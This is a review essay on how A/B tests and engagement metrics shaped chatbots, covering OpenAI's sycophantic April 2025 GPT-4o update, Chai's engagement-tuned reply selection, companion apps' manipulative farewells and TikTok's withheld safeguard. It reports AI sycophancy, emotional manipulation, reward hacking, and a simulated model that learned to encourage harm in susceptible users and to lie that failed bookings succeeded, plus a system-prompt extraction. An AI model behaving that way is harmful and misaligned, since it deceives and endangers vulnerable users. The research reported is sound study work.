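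Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* that hopelessness fell more over ten minutes in the questionnaire group than in the control group (*d* = 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.67). In the questionnaire group, 78% said they had used the resources, against 39% of the control group. Unlike the GPT-3 test, this trial asked people how they felt. But judging from the statistics, the hopelessness result appears to be based on only about 155 of the 374 participants. If those who felt worse were less likely to answer the second time, the benefit could be smaller than it looks.

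Koko obtained consent through its privacy policy and terms of service, which said that it could use people's data for research. It showed users these documents just before the chatbot's first question. Few people read such documents even when they are not in distress, and Koko had selected these users because they seemed to be in crisis. Morris argued that a separate request for consent would have driven many of them away from help. That is a serious concern, but Koko could have shown everyone the hotline number before asking for consent.

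The review board at Stony Brook University, where Morris's co-authors worked, classified the project as "not human subjects research". Jessica Schleider, the psychologist who led the university's team, said that Koko had designed the study and collected the data, and that her lab had only analyzed records without names. Cornell's board had used similar reasoning about Facebook's contagion study. Both boards ruled on the role of their university's staff, not on whether the experiment was safe for the people in it.

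Caplan called the trial "completely, horribly unethical" because it tried an unproven intervention on people who might be suicidal. The control group got the standard response, however, and the other group got the hotline details too if they finished the questionnaire. Eric Perakslis, the chief science and digital officer at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, asked whether any participants had later killed themselves. Morris said that Koko had looked at effects beyond the first ten minutes, but he gave no results.

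## OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users an update that a small group had liked in an A/B test. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, whereas Koko's GPT-3 test reached about 4,000. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI started withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

Most of the public record comes from OpenAI's post-mortem, published on May 2, 2025, and a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

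### The test and the "vibe check"

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated its personality and helpfulness every few months, combining many small training changes into each new version. For the April update, engineers trained many candidates in slightly different ways and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users in an A/B test. Its A/B tests compared how often users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which replies they preferred when shown two side by side, and how much they used the product.

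The winning version was called HH inside the company. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account gives the size of the difference, the number of users in the test or the test's length.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff chat with a model to see how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

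OpenAI has acknowledged a less specific warning than the one the Times's sources describe. It says that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off, but that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy outside the formal review.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had no such test, so it had to weigh the impressions of a few experts against good benchmark scores and a successful A/B test. OpenAI wrote that it went ahead with the launch because of "positive signals" from people who had used HH in the test.

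### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users soon began posting examples of ChatGPT's flattery. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several more worrying examples. In one, a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after an hour the model was insisting he was a messenger from God.

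By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday, April 28, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that his copy of the earlier prompt included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". An OpenAI model designer also said publicly that the system message launched with the update had unintended effects. The prompt probably made the flattery worse, but OpenAI mainly blamed how it had trained the model.

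There are two possible reasons why people in the A/B test liked a model that the public mocked within hours of its release. The loudest critics on X may not have been typical users. The setting was also different, because someone in an A/B test sees only their own conversations and may find praise for their own business plan believable. After the release, people could see that ChatGPT was praising everybody's plans. Neither account tests these explanations.

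### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

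The company believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It has not published the weights, but some invented numbers show how the balance can tip. Suppose a user writes that they have stopped taking their medication. A careful reply, which urges them to call their doctor, scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal. A flattering reply, which congratulates them, scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the total rewards are

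$$R_{\text{careful}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

The careful reply scores higher overall when $w$ is below 0.375. Above that, the model learns in training to congratulate the user, even though the careful reply still scores higher on the main signal.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, the changes to memory and the fresher data may have contributed, and each change had looked beneficial individually. The Times's sources said more definitely that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI has published no comparison of the same model with and without the thumbs signal. Meta's experiment with hearts came closer to such a comparison, and it also made the model gushier.

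OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on user feedback from the start, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Some employees had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

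### Why the A/B test could not correct it

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' choices between side-by-side responses both in training and among the metrics of the A/B test. This made the test less useful as a second check, because it could fail in the same way as the training.

Suppose users' approval of a reply is $H + F$, where $H$ is how much it helps them and $F$ is how much it flatters them. Training on approval can raise either part. A test that measures approval will then show a gain whether the model has become more helpful, more flattering or both. Random assignment can't separate $H$ from $F$, and testing on more users would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of their sum.

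The Journal's report suggests that a model can become more popular with users without becoming much more capable. Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user choices were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' replies and pick the one they prefer.

Flattery brought people back to ChatGPT more often, at least while the test lasted, so daily return did not serve as an independent check. It might have done so if flattery had annoyed people enough to drive them away. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

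A direct measure of flattery would have caught the problem. The vibe check could have caught it too, because the testers were judging the model's behavior rather than its popularity. OpenAI later wrote that the testers' doubts had pointed to "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

### Paleka's selection argument

Drawing on the episode, AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka argued in late 2025 that A/B tests could gradually turn chatbots into products that retain users instead of helping them, even if nobody at the company intends it.

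AI products change often. Paleka counted five announced updates that affected his own use of ChatGPT in October 2025 alone. Companies rely on A/B tests to catch the side effects of these updates. Paleka thinks the main metrics in these tests are probably retention and engagement, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less directly tied to revenue. If a company releases only the updates that do well on retention, he argues, changes that keep users coming back will accumulate, whatever makes them work.

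Some changes will improve retention because they make the model more useful. But a model could also keep users by agreeing with them, ending every answer with an offer to do more, hiding its uncertainty so that they don't try a rival, or encouraging them to treat it as a friend. Paleka compares the process to evolution. Even if engineers changed the model at random, the changes that survived would be the ones that helped retention.

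He also compares it to a simple reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $y$ for a reply it has written and $\alpha$ for the size of the training step. The method updates the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. If the reward $r$ can only be 0 or 1, the model learns from good replies and doesn't change after bad ones. A release decision looks similar:

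$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + r\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the proposed update, and $r$ is 1 if the retention figures are satisfactory and 0 otherwise. Unlike REINFORCE, which uses the rewarded reply to work out which way to move the weights, an A/B test only determines whether engineers keep a $\Delta$ they have already chosen, perhaps to improve the model's coding.

Paleka conceded that this selection pressure is weak. A yes-or-no decision supplies one bit of information per update. Picking the best of five candidates supplies $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, so a company that did this five times a year would get only about 12 bits, which is very little for shaping a model with billions of weights. Paleka did not expect A/B tests to have played a major role in shaping models' behavior so far, but thought this might be changing, partly because OpenAI had bought Statsig.

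The April update supports part of his argument. According to the Times, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had by then become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, and HH did well on it. OpenAI released HH despite its own experts' doubts. The company was selecting for retention, and this favored a sycophantic model.

But the sycophancy came from training, which used far more information than any release decision contains, rather than from selection. The A/B test did not prevent its release. Nobody has published how sycophantic the other finalists were, so it is also unclear how much difference the choice of HH made. If all the finalists had learned from the same thumbs data, OpenAI might have had similar trouble with any of them.

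Paleka's concession may also be too generous to companies that train on the data they collect from live users. LUPO drew on millions of choices a day, each supplying up to one bit of information. Training on live comparisons in this way influences the model much more than using them only to judge each finished update.

HH's flattery was so blatant that public ridicule pushed OpenAI in the other direction and led it to roll back the update within days. Milder flattery might have survived, as it seems to have done in the version OpenAI restored.

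### Which harms could come from this update

That version, called GG, dated from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI restored GG anyway to keep its gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI described A/B tests as a regular step before release, so GG had probably been through one too, but neither account gives the results.

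The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. These are only the cases reporters found, so they don't show how common such crises were or how many would have happened without ChatGPT.

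HH was the default for only about four days, and the Times ties none of its cases to HH in particular. It describes people who used ChatGPT for hours a day throughout the spring and summer of 2025, when the default was mostly GG. The best evidence against HH is the replies users posted while it was live. Those replies were dangerous, and someone may have acted on one, but the screenshots don't show what users did next. There is also no public information about how people in the A/B test fared with HH before the release.

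The best-known death happened two weeks before HH came out. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. He died on April 11, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents his parents. His parents allege that GPT-4o fostered psychological dependence, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

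Other cases came much later. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether. His father's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death.

OpenAI's own estimates also date from after the update. In the fall of 2025, the company said that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI took its sample after replacing GPT-4o as the default model. The figures include everyone who showed these signs, whatever the cause, and there are no comparable figures from before April.

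Some users say that GPT-4o helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told The Wall Street Journal that it talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o, according to the same article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

The evidence that GPT-4o was sycophantic for months is therefore strong, and many detailed reports describe people who got worse while using it. The evidence that it caused particular crises is weaker and mostly untested in court, and very little of it concerns HH. Controlled studies of how chatbot use affects wellbeing did not test HH.

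### The lawsuits

Raine's parents filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it.

In November 2025, six adults and one teenager, or their families, filed seven more suits. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Their claim is about GPT-4o in general, so a verdict might not settle whether the A/B test or the April update hurt anyone.

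A California court coordinated 12 of the cases in San Francisco in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 there were 33. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect it from the stricter rules of product liability. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself is going ahead separately, after a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause it.

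Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that these eight states cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. For the April update, the public record supports the narrower claim that OpenAI chose a sycophantic model partly because people liked it and came back to it. Neither the post-mortem nor the Times shows that OpenAI set out to make the model flatter people.

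### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In its post-mortem, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only an expert's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and to run an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, in which users could try a model and give feedback before launch. The alpha phase would replace some unwitting testers with volunteers, but those volunteers may not resemble the people a flattering model would hurt.

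Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The company said that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that it had worked, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. The statement does not mention the alpha phase. It says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A company can track return visits without trying to maximize time spent, but daily return was one of the measures HH had done well on.

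The most direct fix came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

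These tests therefore included the kind of measure that was missing in April. But if OpenAI used the same scoring method to train GPT-5 and to test it, it risked repeating the old mistake, because the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the method detects. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its earlier fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

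In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The same month, OpenAI reported on an update it had made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the update cut the share of unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

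The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman ordered staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The company told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep such signals from having too much influence, and balanced user feedback with expert review.

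OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. It said publicly that only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model on a given day. According to the Journal's report in To Vima, officials also said in internal meetings that the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision.

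## Companion chatbots tuned by live engagement tests

OpenAI called its April 2025 update a mistake because it wanted ChatGPT to be useful, and the update's flattery interfered with that. Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends, partners or fictional characters, have a less specific purpose, and some developers openly tune them for engagement. The clearest example is Chai, an app whose developers published their method and A/B test results.

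### How Chai chose its replies

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, called engagement and entertainment "the critical property to optimise for social chatbots". They assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating and come back to it more often. Paying people to rate each reply would have been slow and expensive, so the team inferred how engaging a reply was from what users did next.

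Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The team had trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. They then collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, and labeled the replies automatically. Under one rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least one more message (in later versions, at least two). Under another, it counted as engaging unless the user pressed the button to request a different reply.

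The team trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to predict these labels. Given a conversation and a possible reply, it estimated the probability that the reply would count as engaging. In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message and the user saw only the one with the highest score. If $c$ is the conversation so far and $r_1$ to $r_4$ are the drafts, the chosen reply is

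$$r^* = \underset{r \in \{r_1, \dots, r_4\}}{\arg\max}\; P(\text{engaging} \mid r, c)$$

The chatbot's own weights stayed the same. Choosing from 16 drafts made conversations about 14% longer than choosing from four, but it cost more and risked slowing the app. (The team tested slowness too, by adding an artificial delay. One extra second shortened conversations by 3%.)

The first labeling rule treats a user who left out of boredom the same as one who had finished talking. Suppose a user types that they have to be up early. If the chatbot wishes them good night, they will probably leave, and the rule labels that reply a failure. If it asks one more question, they may answer, and the rule labels the reply a success.

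### What happened to conversation length and retention

Chai randomly assigned some users to the chatbot with a reward model and others to the same chatbot without one. In a first test, the team usually tracked the length of their conversations for twelve hours. If a new reward model beat the previous best, the team ran a longer test on new users, in groups of at least 10,000, and recorded who was still using the app over the next thirty days.

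One thirty-day test compared three reward models with a control group that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | up 23.6% | up 12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | up 3.6% | up 24.7% |
| Both | up 16.8% | up 30.3% |

These are relative changes, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying rates. If 10% of the control group had still been active on day 30, a 30% rise would bring that to 13%. The paper is also unfinished in places, with an "X" where some figures should be. Still, the groups were large and randomly assigned, and the retention gains were well outside the margins of error of about 4.5 points.

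The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The second model hardly lengthened them, yet its gain in retention was twice as large. People ask for a different reply when the first one is bad, so the second model was probably filtering out bad replies. Some of Chai's gain in retention may therefore have come from making the product better rather than more habit-forming.

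The team measured conversation length, retention, requests for a different reply and star ratings. None of these shows whether users felt better or worse, slept less, or saw less of their friends. Choosing the replies most likely to get four stars, the top rating, made no clear difference to conversation length, perhaps because users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated.

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) mentions harm to users' wellbeing as a risk, and describes measures to block unsafe content, keep the system stable and make its workings transparent. Chai's *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on combining several models, acknowledges that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". It adds another metric, the average time spent per visiting user. In June 2025 the company announced that training on users' preferences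 had led to "more engaging conversations and longer Day-30 retention".

### Replies that stop people leaving

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. They sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before sending a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

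In five of the six apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described the character grabbing the user by the arm.

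A language model wrote the user's side of these exchanges, although the paper's summary calls them "real farewells". A chatbot might behave differently with someone it has talked to for months. But real users did say goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations from three other sources, and more often in long ones.

Chai's figure was the lowest of the five, which is surprising because its developers had trained it on whether conversations continued. They may have changed the system since 2023. The audit can't show where any of these replies came from. Engagement tests could have favored them, but the chatbots could also have picked up clingy dialogue from fiction or from their character instructions.

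De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 US adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

People who got the polite goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. All five manipulative replies kept them longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper reports that engagement rose by up to 14 times, which sounds dramatic because almost nobody in the control group wrote anything more, while the time people stayed rose by 82 seconds.

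Statistical analysis linked the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, not to enjoyment or guilt, although guilt may need a relationship longer than 15 minutes. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. Needy and coercive replies made them much more inclined to quit the app, but the "one more thing" reply did not. A company that tested all five replies on real users might therefore drop the needy and coercive ones because they lose customers, but keep the "one more thing" reply, even though participants also rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

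### Training that singles out susceptible users

A chatbot could also treat most people well and a few badly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce such a model. The experiments used only simulated users, played by other language models.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been safety-trained. In each round, the simulated users rated the model's replies, and the team trained it to write more replies like those that got a thumbs-up. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist and within a few rounds was encouraging users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and who liked being encouraged.

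The team then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. A short background text visible to the model hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The text for the other 98% presented them as independent, and these users did not reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice, which earned it the most approval from both groups. It did the same when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

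This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but backfired when the model's task was to book tickets. There, the model learned to talk users out of booking, whereas without the filter it had learned to lie that failed bookings had gone through.

The simulation assumes that a few people reliably reward replies that harm them and that the model can recognize these people from what they write. Both assumptions are plausible, but the simulation can't show how common such people are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiment with real users, which would have been costly and possibly unethical.

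The simulation's main finding remains untested on real users. The closest later test is Meta's experiment with hearts, but Han and colleagues don't compare how their models treated more and less susceptible people.

### Controlled trials of wellbeing

Several research teams have randomly assigned volunteers to different chatbots and asked how they felt afterwards. In a trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

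People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who used text. Both the engaging-voice and neutral-voice groups ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. People who had personal conversations ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones.

The team adjusted these comparisons for time spent, which weakens the benefit of random assignment. The assigned version influenced how long people talked, so if the engaging voice harmed people by keeping them talking, the adjustment would hide some of that harm. Many people also dropped out. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, the trial recruited 2,539 people, so 61% didn't finish.

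The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the team allowed for their scores at the start or after the first week. But nobody assigned them to heavy use. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness could have been seasonal.

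According to the companion report, the researchers recruited volunteers instead of experimenting on ordinary users because they believed people should know about experiments on emotional wellbeing and opt in to them. Within weeks, OpenAI released the April update after an ordinary A/B test. That test was not designed to study wellbeing, although the model being tested could plainly affect users' wellbeing.

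Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a cleaner test of engaging design in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They directly adjusted an open model's internal activity to control how warm and eager for a relationship it was. They then assigned 2,028 UK adults to different settings for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday.

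People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100 in the first session but only 4 by the twentieth. They still became more attached to the warm versions. They were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and keener by a similar amount to seek AI companionship in future. The moderately warm setting produced more attachment than any other, including the warmest.

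Emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations between the two groups. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, showed no significant difference either. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect over four weeks. People assigned to talk about emotional subjects did end with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

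In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. But this group spent as much time with other people, felt as well understood by them, and showed no difference in mood. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

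Chatbots can also relieve loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, the app that did not try to stop users from leaving. Students' loneliness fell faster over a semester with the app than without it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and one in which daily texting with a human peer worked better.

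Evidence over longer periods is mostly correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This finding has the same problem as the result on heavy use, and almost two thirds of the users had dropped out. A randomized trial described in a later section found that people who gave up AI became less lonely (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026), but it tested AI use as a whole rather than comparing designs.

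### The weakest link

Chai's tests leave little doubt that a company can use random assignment to find a chatbot that people talk to more. The evidence is weakest for the next step, that a more engaging chatbot worsens wellbeing. The trials found more attachment and slightly less satisfaction with other people, but no general decline in mood or mental health from a warmer or more flattering design.

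But none of these trials tested a chatbot version that had been chosen because it increased engagement in a test. The adult volunteers talked with the chatbots for a few minutes a day, for a month at most. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT, and some companion chatbot users are teenagers.

The trials could also have missed serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot treats 2% of its users the way the model in the simulation did, and their emotional health falls by a full standard deviation, a severe decline. The average for all users would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, too little for even Kirk and colleagues' trial to detect.

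Companies are in the best position to find out whether tuning chatbots for engagement harms users. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* notes a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots. Chai already had random groups of at least 10,000 people and followed them for thirty days. With their consent, it could also have surveyed them about their well-being. By the standard formula, about 6,300 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations, provided that the survey also reached people who had stopped using the app. An average could miss harm to a small minority, so Chai would also need a measure such as the number of people in each group whose mental health had sharply declined.

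## TikTok's withholding of a safety feature from a control group

In 2021 TikTok built a safeguard for its recommender system, gave it to about 90% of its US users and withheld it from the rest. The new version was the safer one, unlike in the OpenAI and Chai tests, where the new version was the one that might hurt people. Facebook had run similar tests, but the record of TikTok's test includes a detailed review of what one 16-year-old user saw. He was in the control group when he died by suicide in February 2022.

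Most of the evidence about this test comes from a 14-page internal document that TikTok wrote in March 2023. TikTok later handed it over in litigation and a court sealed it, but Bloomberg Businessweek obtained it and reported on it on August 4, 2026. In October 2026, more claims became public from a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general alleges that some users turned on a safety tool that did nothing. No court has decided the lawsuit.

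### What the safeguard was meant to do

TikTok's For You feed plays a series of videos that a recommender system chooses using signals such as likes, follows and viewing history. Someone who watches several sad videos may therefore get more of them, and watching those brings still more. TikTok's document calls this a filter bubble.

TikTok already had some rules to vary its recommendations, such as not recommending two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. On December 16, 2021, the company announced in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* that it was testing ways to avoid runs of similar videos about subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. TikTok wrote that such a video "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". The company was also trying to detect when a feed had narrowed to a few subjects,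 such as loneliness or weight loss.

Ordinary moderation can't solve this problem because it reviews videos one at a time and removes those that break the rules. A video of someone crying after a breakup breaks no rule. The system has to look at the whole sequence of videos a person has watched to detect that they have seen 200 like it.

The announcement mentioned testing and said that experts in medicine, clinical psychology and AI ethics were informing the work. It did not mention that some users would go without the safeguard so that TikTok could compare them with everyone else.

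### Who went without it, and why

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that TikTok kept 10% of its US users, an estimated 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. TikTok chose them at random and did not exclude minors. The document's term for the test is "backtest", another word for a holdback.

The document also explains the decision as "a delicate balance" between safety and being able to measure the effect on daily active users and other "core metrics", according to Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*. Stanciuc writes that TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure that investors watch. On this account, the company recognized the safety risk to the control group and accepted it in order to measure the effect on use. However, the explanation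 dates from more than a year after the test began, and the people who designed the test may have described their reasons differently.

TikTok gave the change to 90% of users at once, which suggests that it already thought the change was an improvement. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* contrasts the test with Google's practice of trying a new feature on a small group first and expanding later. However, a company may also release a safety feature widely because it is under pressure to do something. At a hearing in October 2021, two months before the announcement, senators had questioned TikTok about harmful recommendations to children.

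Pixel Envy also asks whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safeguard if it had reduced daily use. There is no public answer. Facebook faced a similar choice in its "bad for the world" test and adopted a weaker version of the change after the stronger one reduced visits.

The published accounts differ on whether TikTok took a safeguard away from the control group or never gave it to them. Stanciuc writes that TikTok kept them on the old feed, while Carville writes that the company switched the safeguard off for them. Switching it off would leave them worse off than before the test, which would be harder to defend than giving them the safeguard late.

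### Chase Nasca's account

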